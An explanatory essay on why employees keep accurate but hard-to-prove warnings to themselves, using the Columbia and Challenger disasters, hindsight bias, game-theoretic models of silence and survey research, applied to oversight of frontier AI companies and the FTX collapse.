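# Why accurate early warnings about AI organizations go unvoiced, and how to elicit them

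## What an unvoiced warning is

An unvoiced warning is a suspicion that something is wrong in an organization, held by someone who tells no one or only a friend. Accident investigators have found that people had such suspicions before several disasters, and management researchers have studied for more than two decades why people withhold them. The question has become pressing for companies that build advanced AI, because outsiders see little of their work and a mistake could harm people who have no connection with the company.

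In one unusually well documented case, a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch on January 16, 2003, and hit the left wing. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, feared that the wing might burn through on the way home. The launch film did not show exactly where the foam had struck, so Rocha asked his managers to seek outside help in photographing the wing in orbit. On January 22 the shuttle program's managers called the effort off. Rocha then wrote an email that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded his readers of the NASA posters that told staff to speak up about anything unsafe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later printed the email in full in *Decision-making during the flight*. Rocha showed a printed copy to a colleague but never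 sent the email because, he told the board, he did not want to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

Rocha had good reason to worry but could not prove that the damage was serious. His team needed the photographs to establish how bad it was, but the managers would not ask for photographs without evidence of a "mandatory need". In the draft, Rocha (2003) conceded that the engineers might not reach a confident answer even with the photographs.

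### The terms

Rocha was an insider, someone whose work or close ties give them information about an organization that the public lacks. Insiders include employees, contractors, board members and former staff, and sometimes a spouse or housemate. Rocha's fear for the wing was a hard-to-justify concern, a suspicion based on real observations that the holder could not prove to a sceptical listener. His team had estimates of the foam's size and speed and knew which parts of the wing were most vulnerable. This evidence looked thin to the managers, and Rocha (2011), in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, listed "weak evidence for managers to weigh" among the causes of the failure.

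Voice means telling someone who could act on it about a problem, when one's job does not require it. Silence means holding back a concern. Morrison (2014), in the review *Employee Voice and Silence*, adds that a person with nothing to say is not silent in this sense. This makes silence hard to measure from outside, because if nobody at a company complains, the employees may be afraid or the company may be well run. One person can also do both within days, as Rocha did when he asked for the photographs but kept back the blunter message.

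Whistleblowing is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organization. It overlaps with voice, though researchers define the overlap differently. In *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, Morrison (2023) limits voice to informal communication up the hierarchy and excludes reports to outsiders. She also calls ethical matters the field's most significant blind spot, because the standard questionnaires do not cover speaking up about fraud, harassment or other misconduct. Findings about employees who withhold suggestions may therefore apply only partly to an employee who suspects the chief executive of lying.

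Explanations of silence rely largely on two beliefs. Psychological safety is the belief that one will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. Futility is the belief that speaking up would change nothing. A person can feel safe speaking up and still see no point in it. The day after the managers' decision, a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the photographs through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the managers were unlikely to change their minds without definitive data. Futility explains this refusal better than fear does, though fear may have kept him from sending the email.

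### Five places where a warning can stop

For a warning to prevent harm, someone must notice a sign of trouble, judge what it means and tell a person who could act. That person must then believe the warning and act on it. People may say "Nobody warned us" when any of these five steps failed. The Columbia board found several kinds of failure in both of NASA's shuttle disasters. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's report, which mentions "concerns not voiced, information overlooked or dropped from briefings".

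Whether people notice a problem depends on what information they can access. Three camera sites were in a position to film the foam strike, but one lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and the third filmed only the upper side of the wing. Better instruments or wider access to existing data might have supplied the missing view, but braver engineers would not have. The same problem arises in a company when each employee sees one account or one test result and nobody sees them together.

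People can know the facts and still persuade themselves that there is no cause for alarm. Engineers entered the foam's estimated size and speed into Crater, a program that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat tiles. The predicted hole was deeper than the tile. They discounted the result, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used in those tests. On January 24 the team reported that its analysis, which had large uncertainties, did not show a threat to the flight. Earlier shuttles had lost foam and landed safely, and NASA had accepted the risk at a formal review one mission before.

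A hotline does not correct a mistaken judgement. For that, an organization can hold a pre-mortem, an exercise in which a team assumes its plan has already failed and writes down why. It can also appoint an assigned dissenter, a person or team told to argue against a plan whatever they believe, or run an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on outcomes that matter to the organization and the prices act as forecasts. A market is particularly useful because it can combine several weak suspicions that the employees who hold them would not want to defend in a meeting.

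Rocha's email stopped at the telling step. His team also considered adding a slide about the photographs to its briefing for managers, but dropped the idea. Fear, futility and confusion about where to take a concern all matter at this step. Rocha later wondered whether the team should have filed a "Chit", a formal request that would have forced an official response. An anonymous channel, which lets people report a concern without the recipient learning who sent it, can reduce fear, but it offers little to someone who expects the recipient to ignore the report. Research that Morrison reviews supports treating fear and futility separately, because silence depends most on psychological safety, while voice depends most on the expected impact of speaking.

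Before the Challenger disaster, people spoke up but did not persuade their listeners. On January 27, 1986, the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued by telephone that cold weather would slow the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints. NASA officials asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern. "I couldn't quantify it", he later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident; he knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". The company first recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA official replied that he was appalled. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour and came back in favour of launching.

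Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who had presented the original recommendation, described the reversal to the commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Normally the engineers had to show that a launch was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that the proof was impossible. Five of the seals did not fail, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. Anonymity would not have helped Boisjoly, whose listeners knew who he was and what he thought. It can even hurt at this step, because recipients cannot weigh the expertise of a sender they do not know. A rule that kept the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch would have been more useful, as would a way to reach more senior managers. Stanley Reinartz, the NASA project manager, decided not to raise the matter with his superiors, and the commission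 thought it highly unlikely that the people in charge would have launched had they known all the facts.

Managers may also believe a warning and still not act on it. In emails on January 22, 2003, Columbia's senior managers acknowledged to one another that a large enough piece of foam could destroy a shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that they were "asking the right question and admitting the danger", but that little followed. One reason appears in notes the board obtained, in which Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reportedly said that pictures were not worth pursuing because "we couldn't do anything about it". At this point it helps to have an official with the authority to stop the work, or a duty to answer concerns in writing. After the accident, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority and gave its engineering director a seat on the management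 team. Rocha welcomed the changes but observed that managers are most sensitive to dissent right after an accident and become less so with time.

An organization that responds to every failure with a new reporting line is assuming that the break was at the third step.

### Why "accurate" is a difficult word

Rocha's unsent email was mostly accurate as a warning. He was right that the damage might be grave and that NASA needed pictures, but less right about where to look. In the draft, he focused on tiles and the landing gear door. The physical cause of the loss, according to the board's findings as Spaceflight Now published them, was a breach in the heat protection on the leading edge of the wing. An email that Rocha did send that morning had also listed the leading-edge panels as one of three critical locations. In retrospect, it is easy to mistake such a warning for a correct prediction.

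Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias, which Roese and Vohs, in *Hindsight Bias* (2012), describe as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that preceded an event. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, among them a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading an added final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Readers without an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while readers told that the British had won gave it 57.2%, which raised the odds by a factor of about 2.6. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, and its odds roughly doubled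 on average.

The participants also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. In two further experiments, people overestimated how much they would have known without being told the outcome, and how much others had known. Anyone who asks after a scandal how the staff could have missed it is in the same position, because they already know the outcome.

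People's memory of their own doubts is similarly unreliable. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's upcoming trips abroad and later to recall their predictions. People remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a recent experiment with 399 participants, found that people's memory of how confident they had felt before a task shifted modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation, towards how well they then did. An insider who says "I always knew" may therefore be sincere but remember a stronger suspicion than the one they had.

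The size of the bias is still unsettled. FORRT, a project that tracks repeat studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. The wider evidence is firmer, since researchers have found the bias in settings as different as medical diagnosis and labour disputes.

Selection adds a separate distortion, which would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect. After a collapse, journalists and investigators look for people who had doubts. Nobody conducts the same search at a company that turned out to be sound, so false alarms, meaning concerns that someone raises and that turn out to be wrong, mostly vanish from the record, along with mistaken suspicions that nobody ever raised. Some invented numbers for 100 companies show how much this can matter:

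| | Fraud comes to light | No fraud comes to light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider suspected fraud | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| No insider suspected fraud | 1 | 59 | 60 |

In this example, insiders suspected four of the five frauds, but 36 of their 40 suspicions came to nothing. The probability of a suspicion given a fraud is therefore 80%, while the probability of a fraud given a suspicion is 10%. An investigator who studies only the frauds would miss the second figure and conclude that insiders usually know. The suspicions are still useful, because fraud is six times as common where an insider suspected it as where nobody did. That would justify a discreet look at the accounts but not a public accusation.

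A fair test of insiders' judgement therefore needs concerns recorded before the outcome, including those that proved groundless. Warning people about hindsight bias is a poor substitute, because it has no discernible effect according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), although helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. Rocha's draft was recorded in time, since he wrote it while Columbia was still in orbit. But an accident board has no reason to collect the worried drafts that engineers wrote before safe landings, so the groundless concerns are missing.

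### Frontier AI companies and the FTX connection

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train and test a model before the public can use it, and largely decide for themselves how much of the results to disclose. If managers cut a safety test short or mislead the board, regulators and journalists will usually find out only if an insider tells them.

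FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange and built no AI models, but it put a lot of money into AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major funder of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good. Many of them give priority to reducing the risks of advanced AI. The FTX Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in its first year and named the safe development of AI among its interests (*Announcing the Future Fund*). Bankman-Fried also led a $580 million investment round for Anthropic (Fortune, 2022). FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to New York Times figures cited in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Some $500 million of that went to Anthropic, so most of the money was investment,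 not charity. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Groups that worked on preventing catastrophes now had to ask which of their own friends and colleagues had distrusted him, and whom those people had told.

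## Theory: why each insider can have good reason to stay silent

Anyone who distrusted Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed had to decide whether to tell someone. Every insider with a concern that is hard to justify faces the same decision, and economists and social psychologists have built simple models of it. The people in these models are mostly careful and well-meaning, yet often nobody gives the warning.

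### The decision to speak

Take an engineer at a frontier AI company who suspects that a colleague has deleted bad results from a safety test. For her, speaking is worthwhile if

chance of being right × chance of being heeded × harm averted > personal cost

The harm is weighted by how much she cares about it, which matters when the people at risk are strangers. The cost includes lost promotions and friendships, as well as the embarrassment of a false alarm. Because the factors on the left are multiplied, one very small factor can make the product small even when the other two are large. For example, an engineer who is certain of a catastrophe gains nothing by telling a manager who never listens.

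In these terms, futility is a low chance of being heeded, and a lack of psychological safety is a high expected harm from speaking. The review *Employee Voice and Silence* calls this kind of calculation incomplete, because fear can stop people from finishing it, and because people learn that contradicting superiors is dangerous and apply that rule even to an approachable manager. A frightened person may therefore stay silent even when the inequality would lead a calm person to speak.

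Weak proof affects both sides of the inequality. It makes the engineer less likely to be heeded, because her manager cannot see what she saw and has to consider how often people say such things when nothing is wrong. A grudge or misunderstanding can easily cause a bad feeling about a colleague but rarely results in a log file with missing entries. Weak proof also makes speaking up riskier for the engineer, because if the inquiry finds nothing, she cannot defend herself by showing her grounds, and colleagues may take an honest mistake for malice.

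Suppose two engineers each think it 60% likely that someone deleted the results. One has the log file and a 50% chance that her manager will act. The other has only an impression and a 10% chance. The first should speak if preventing the harm matters to her more than about 3.3 times as much as what she would lose by speaking. For the second, the threshold is about 17 times. If the second would also lose twice as much by speaking, the harm must be ten times as great before she should speak, even though both are equally sure that someone deleted the results.

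A manager cannot solve this just by promising to act on every report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* models a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. If the principal intervenes only after the monitor reports, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported, and can threaten to retaliate when that happens. A principal who responds too readily therefore receives no reports. In the inequality, raising the chance that a report is heeded can also raise the personal cost of making it.

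### Many witnesses, one warning

The engineer may not be the only one who noticed, and she may hope someone else will speak. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game and links it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders. In the game, n people see the same problem. If at least one speaks, all receive a benefit b. Each person who speaks loses c, which is less than b. A lone witness would therefore always speak, but when there are several, each would prefer that someone else did.

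Suppose the witnesses cannot coordinate and all behave alike, so that each stays silent with the same probability q. A witness who speaks gets b − c for certain. A witness who stays silent gets b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). If speaking paid better than silence, everyone would speak, and then each would do better to leave it to the rest. If silence paid better, nobody would speak, and then each would want to. The behaviour is stable only when the two pay the same:

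b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

It follows that q^(n−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n stay silent is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If speaking costs half of what it brings each witness, the formula gives these figures:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
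| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

Each person speaks less often in a larger group, as expected, but more surprisingly, the group as a whole also becomes less likely to produce a warning (last column). Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, derived the same pattern for animals that spot a predator. When the harm to the caller from giving the alarm is 30% of the damage the alarm prevents, the chance that no animal calls is 9% in a pair, 26% in a group of ten and 29% in a group of fifty.

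The dilemma disappears if everyone knows whose turn it is. Archetti gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which take turns as lookout with little overlap. An organization can do the same by making one person responsible for reporting a certain kind of problem. If some witnesses would lose less than others by speaking up, the one who would lose the least should go first. In a company, that may be somebody with savings or another job offer.

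Experiments support only part of the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were less likely to have no volunteers at all, which contradicts the theory. Adding some randomness to people's choices in the model was enough to explain the difference.

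Another explanation is that some people want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave a $10 bonus to every member of a group except one. Any member with a bonus could give up $1 or $4 so that the one without would receive the rest of a bonus. Between 15% and 36% volunteered as soon as they could, which makes sense only for someone who would rather act than let someone else do it. If 15% of employees are like this, the chance that a group has none of them is 20% for a group of ten and below 1% for a group of thirty. However, the share of immediate volunteers fell when the cost rose from $1 to $4, so it may be lower still among employees who would risk their careers by speaking up.

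A larger group may also help when each volunteer makes volunteering easier for the others. For example, an employer who could quietly dismiss one critic would struggle to dismiss ten. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the burden on each volunteer drops steeply as more join in. Larger groups can then be more likely to succeed, if the burden is low to begin with. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, studied people who bear different burdens and found that the chance of success can rise over some range of group sizes and fall over another. The theory therefore strongly supports the prediction that each witness will speak less often in a larger group, but only weakly supports predictions about whether the whole group will stay silent.

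All of this assumes that one report is enough. A manager may not take a hard-to-justify concern seriously until two or three people raise it. A witness who speaks alone then incurs c and achieves nothing, so each witness is right to stay silent as long as the others do, and the silence can continue indefinitely.

### Weak evidence that adds up

Several weak observations can be much stronger evidence together than apart. Suppose that 2% of companies conceal failed safety tests, so the odds that a randomly chosen company does so are 1 to 49. Five employees of one company each notice a different oddity, such as a test that ended early or a manager who dodged a question. Each oddity is twice as likely at a company that conceals results as at an honest one, so each doubles the odds.

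An employee who knows of one oddity should put the odds at 2 to 49, a probability of about 4%. Each further independent oddity doubles the odds, so two bring the probability to 7.5%, three to 14%, and all five to about 40% (odds of 32 to 49). Nobody in the company thinks the probability is that high, because nobody has seen more than one of the five. At 4%, each employee also has little reason to accept the drawbacks of speaking up, so employees will not start pooling their evidence on their own. Somebody has to ask each of them, or make it easy to contribute a little information, as an internal prediction market does.

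The gain depends on the observations being independent. If all five employees heard the same rumour from the same colleague, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 4%. An investigator who counted the five reports as independent observations would overstate the risk tenfold, so it is more useful to ask people what they saw themselves, and who told them the rest, than how worried they are.

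Employees who noticed nothing also provide evidence. Suppose an employee in a position to notice has a 20% chance of seeing an oddity at a concealing company and a 10% chance at an honest one. If twenty people were in that position and fifteen saw nothing, each of the fifteen multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.8/0.9, and the probability drops from 40% to about 10%. A hotline collects only the five reports, so the other fifteen answers are missing unless someone asks for them.

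A wrongdoer can also undermine the pooling of reports by limiting the number of witnesses. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) compares ways of handling several accusations against one person. If a court adds the accusations together and punishes severely, an offender has reason to avoid creating many witnesses. Someone who has seen one offence can then infer that there are probably no other witnesses, expects to accuse alone, and holds back. In the model, reports become almost worthless as evidence and offences are frequent.

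### Following the people in front

Colleagues often see what others decide without learning why. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead to an informational cascade, in which a person's best choice is to copy those who chose earlier, whatever their own information suggests. Their choice then doesn't reveal that information to others.

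Suppose reviewers at an AI company decide one after another whether to approve a new model, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer runs a private check that gives the right answer two times in three. Each sees the earlier decisions but not the results of the earlier checks, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. Ana's check comes out well, and she approves.
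2. Ben's check also comes out well, and he approves. A bad result would have cancelled out Ana's good one, and he would have tossed a coin.
3. Carla's check comes out badly. The two approvals outweigh it, since they still leave a 56% chance that the model is safe, and she approves.
4. Dev's check comes out badly too. He knows that Carla would have approved whatever she found, so her approval tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and he approves.

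Everyone after Dev reasons as he did. Twenty reviewers could approve the model this way even if eighteen of their checks had come out badly. If they had compared results, they would have put the odds that the model was unsafe at about 65,000 to 1. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, a long line of such reviewers settles on the wrong answer 29% of the time. One reviewer working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so all the later approvals barely improve accuracy.

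Carla weighed her bad result against her colleagues' decisions and honestly concluded that the model was probably safe. The warning stopped at the judging step, and an anonymous channel would not have recovered it, because she had nothing she wanted to report. It would have helped if the reviewers had passed on their results along with their decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the two arrangements and find that when people can see earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary signals changes what everyone does.

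Cascades are also fragile. Carla and Dev know that the agreement around them is based on at most two good results, so a modest piece of public news can reverse it. A belief that a whole company appears to hold can therefore collapse within days, even if no one lied about it.

### Hidden doubts

Other people keep their doubts but hide them. The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. In Kuran's model of political revolutions, people choose a side by weighing reputation, which improves with the size of the camp they join, against integrity, which means avoiding the discomfort of pretending. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because one voice in a whole country hardly matters. One voice matters more in a company of 200 people, so an insider there may also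 consider that effect.

Because a critic's reputation depends on how many others are speaking out, people wait for one another. Suppose ten employees privately distrust their chief executive. The first would say so once one other person had, the second once two others had, and so on up to the tenth. Nobody is willing to go first, so the employees look content. If one outsider then criticizes the chief executive in public, the first employee joins in, then the second, and eventually all ten. But if the third employee had needed four others to speak first instead of three, only two employees would have spoken. An observer could hardly have told these two companies apart beforehand.

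Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 the Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Afterwards, once people had revealed the views they had been hiding, the revolution looked inevitable. Many of the Shah's supporters had changed sides because he seemed likely to lose. So the critics who appear after any leader's fall will include both people who had doubted for years and people who have just found it convenient to doubt.

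People who hide their doubts also mislead one another. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group systematically misjudge what their peers think. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early case that the psychologist Daniel Katz found in a survey of American students. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed most other members disagreed with them, and they consistently voted for exclusion. The same thing can happen in a lecture, where confused students ask no questions because nobody else has raised a hand and each concludes that the others have understood.

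In large groups, people often misjudge what others think because they listen to an unrepresentative few. Studies of prisons found that guards with the most hardline views tended to act as spokesmen, and other guards concluded that their colleagues were harsher than they were. Staff at a company could make the same mistake if its keenest believers do most of the talking.

Senior people can also misjudge what their peers think. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, argued that when a company performs poorly, its outside directors tend to underestimate how much their fellow directors share their worries about its strategy. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this is most likely on boards whose members differ in background and have few friends among the other directors, contrary to the usual view that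 boards stay quiet because their members are too close.

Someone who wrongly believes that no colleague shares their worry will underestimate the chance of being listened to and overestimate how much speaking up would hurt them. Telling staff how many of their colleagues share a worry could therefore get people to speak even if the rules and the evidence stay the same.

### Two standards of evidence

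The 40% probability in the pooling example is far too low to justify dismissing anyone, but more than enough to justify looking at the test logs. The two steps have different thresholds because mistakes in each do different amounts of harm. If F is the harm done by acting against an innocent person and M is the harm done by failing to act against a guilty one, acting makes sense when the probability of guilt is above F/(F + M). If punishing an innocent person is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 90%.

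Checking the logs discreetly takes a few days of someone's time and does little harm to an innocent person. If missing a real concealment would be nineteen times as bad as making a pointless check, checking is justified once the probability of concealment reaches 5%. One employee's evidence puts it at 4%, just below that threshold, but combining the independent evidence of two employees raises it to 7.5%.

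Organizations get into trouble when they require proof of a problem before they will investigate it, as NASA did when engineers asked for photographs of Columbia's wing. Treating a report as an accusation has the same effect. Employees know they will need to be about 90% sure to defend it, so they don't report concerns they think are 10% or 40% likely to be right.

Milder consequences for the accused can make reports more informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) found that witnesses report more readily when they expect others to, and that heavy punishment makes their reports less informative. One of its remedies is to reduce the punishment. In a company, this suggests that a report should first lead to a question or a check, and that dismissing the accused should be possible only after someone has found independent evidence. Some checks should also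 take place when nobody has reported anything. Otherwise each check would reveal that somebody had talked, and people would stop reporting to managers who respond too readily.

### When silence is right

Some concerns should stay unvoiced. If every suspicious insider in the earlier example of 100 companies had gone to the press, they would have accused nine honest companies for each fraudulent one. A vague suspicion is also very hard to answer, because a manager whose staff call him "not quite straight" can't produce a document that proves them wrong.

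People can also make accusations to harm a rival or a strict supervisor, and they will do so more often if accusing someone carries little risk. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 managers are guilty of something serious. Honest witnesses report half of the guilty, and malicious or careless people report 1% of the innocent, which gives about ten true reports and ten false ones. A new channel then removes the risk of reporting, so honest witnesses report 80% of the guilty, and malicious or careless people report 5% of the innocent. There are now 16 true reports and 49 false ones. The channel adds six true reports, but the share of reports that are true falls from about half to about a quarter, and a busy recipient may begin to ignore them all.

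A person who risks a job to say something is more believable than one who risks nothing. That risk discourages malicious reports, but it also discourages people who are timid or poor, and it is hardest on honest people who lack proof. Asking for details of what the sender saw is a better way to screen reports than relying on fear, because an honest witness can supply those details more easily than a liar.

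An insider also has options between an accusation and silence. The engineer could ask why the test file has fewer entries than the previous month's. Asking shares her evidence without accusing anyone, and it gives an innocent colleague the chance to explain. Even if she has good reason not to speak publicly, she may still be wrong not to ask the person who keeps the logs.

### What the models predict

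Researchers can check each of these models against what people in real organizations do.

| Model | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Speak-or-stay-silent inequality | Protection from retaliation brings out few extra reports where staff expect managers to ignore them |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Each witness is less likely to speak when more colleagues know, and more likely when the task is clearly theirs |
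| Pooling | Combined estimates beat those of a typical insider, but only if the insiders saw different things |
| Informational cascade | People report more problems if they record their judgement before they learn what colleagues decided |
| Preference falsification | Anonymous answers are more critical than signed ones, and open criticism comes in sudden waves |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Staff underestimate how many colleagues share their concern, and more of them speak once they learn the true number |

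Two of these models, the cascade and preference falsification, are easy to confuse from outside because both look like general agreement that suddenly breaks. An anonymous survey can distinguish them if people are asked both whether they trust the safety tests and what they found in their own checks. People who have been hiding their doubts will say they don't trust the tests. Someone in Carla's position will sincerely say she does, so her bad result will come to light only through the second question.

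## What employees say when asked why they kept quiet

The models differ on why people keep quiet, and one way to compare them is to ask people who did. Researchers have done this since at least 1991, mostly at ordinary companies about problems such as an incompetent boss. Since 2024, a few groups have also questioned staff at frontier AI companies, though with much weaker methods.

### Interviews with people who held back

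For *Driving Fear Out of the Workplace* (1991), the consultants Kathleen Ryan and Daniel Oestreich interviewed 260 people at 22 American organizations. About 70% said they had hesitated to speak up because they feared repercussions. *Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000), a theoretical article that draws on such findings, argues that silence can spread through a whole organization. Many managers dislike negative feedback, and some believe that employees look out mainly for themselves and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers make decisions at the top and rarely ask for criticism. Their employees compare experiences and come to agree that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. The managers then take the lack of disagreement as a sign that all is well.

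Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) collected new evidence for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They interviewed 40 employees, and 34 of them remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which is hard to prove. Twelve of the 40 had worried that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and eleven had worried about damaging a relationship. Ten thought that speaking up would be futile. Nine feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight did not want to upset or embarrass somebody else. (An interviewee could give more than one reason.)

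These answers suggest that the personal risk of speaking up is often social. A law against dismissing whistleblowers would reassure the nine who feared punishment, but it could not stop colleagues from thinking less of someone for speaking up.

Most of the people who had kept quiet also said that their colleagues knew about the problem and felt just as unable to raise it. This counts against pluralistic ignorance as a general explanation, since these employees believed that others shared their concern. Their answers better fit the volunteer's dilemma and Kuran's account of people waiting for others to speak up.

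*The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain et al., 2019) tested the volunteer's dilemma more directly, with a survey of employees and two experiments. When people thought their peers already knew about an issue, they felt less responsible for telling a manager and were less likely to do so. This supports the prediction that each witness is less likely to speak up when more colleagues know. It does not settle whether a larger team as a whole is more likely to stay silent, which is also the weaker part of the theory.

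A weakness of interviews like these is that people are explaining decisions they made months or years ago, and they may choose the reason that makes them look best, such as "Nobody would have listened" instead of "I was scared". Some may also remember being more concerned than they were at the time, as research on hindsight bias would predict.

### The rule about solid data

Some people stay silent without weighing up anything. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They started from interviews with nearly 200 people at a large technology company. In an earlier article, *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), they had reported that about half of the people they interviewed there did not feel it was safe to speak up. From the interviews and later surveys they identified five unspoken rules:

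- A boss who helped to create a procedure will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak up.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms your career.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly also reported more silence, even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for differences in personality and working conditions. The data came from questionnaires, so silence could also strengthen the beliefs, because someone who has already kept quiet may adopt one as an excuse.

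The rule about solid data matters most for hard-to-justify concerns, because people who have them cannot meet it. If the five employees in the pooling example all followed it, nobody would report anything. Even if their manager were willing to look into a 5% suspicion, the manager would never hear of it, because the employees apply a much higher threshold of their own. Rocha seems to have followed both this rule and the one about not going over the boss's head.

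Employees have some reason to follow the rule. In *To Speak Up Effectively or Often?*, Brykman and Raver (2021) found that managers and peers thought better of people whose suggestions were well reasoned and feasible. The rule also spares managers many half-formed complaints, but it applies to warnings as well as suggestions. The company loses little if an employee spends another month working out an idea for a better testing procedure. But an employee who suspects that a colleague is deleting test results may be unable to learn more without access to the colleague's files, and the company may release the model in the meantime.

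A manager who tells staff to "bring me solutions, not problems" makes the rule explicit. A manager who wants to hear weak evidence would have to say so and specify what kind, such as any test that ended early, even if the employee can't explain why. Detert and Edmondson measured how strongly people held the rule but didn't test whether a manager can persuade them to drop it.

### Fear or futility

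In the 2003 interviews, which are often cited as evidence that fear keeps people quiet, fear was clearly the main reason if it includes worry about one's reputation and relationships. If it means only fear of punishment, slightly more people mentioned the futility of speaking up than mentioned fear.

Expected impact matters most for voice, meaning speaking up, while psychological safety matters most for silence. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and then followed employees for six months. According to *Employee Voice and Silence*, this contradicts what most researchers had taken for granted, namely that voice and silence are opposites, so that anything that encourages people to speak up should reduce silence by the same amount. The proposed explanation is that voice depends more on the motivational system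 that drives people towards rewards, and silence more on the one that makes them hold back from threats. Silence was also more closely linked to burnout than voice was.

Voice and silence can be statistically independent, even though a person either reports a particular concern or doesn't, because the studies measured how often people spoke up and held back in general. Suppose Erin notices ten problems in a month and reports five, while Frank notices two and reports one. Erin scores higher than Frank on both voice and silence, although each reports half of what they notice. Part of the independence may come from such differences in how many problems people see. To raise any single concern, an employee still has to believe both that speaking up is worthwhile and that the consequences are bearable.

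Even so, a company cannot infer from frequent suggestions that its staff are holding nothing back. Erin's manager hears from her every week and still doesn't know about five problems. An employer would learn more by asking separately how many concerns people had raised and how many they had kept to themselves.

Culture seems to affect futility and fear differently. A study covered by the same review asked employees in 33 countries why they stayed silent. In countries where people more readily accept large differences in power, employees more often kept quiet out of resignation or to protect others, but no more often out of fear. People in strict hierarchies may therefore mainly learn that their opinion does not count.

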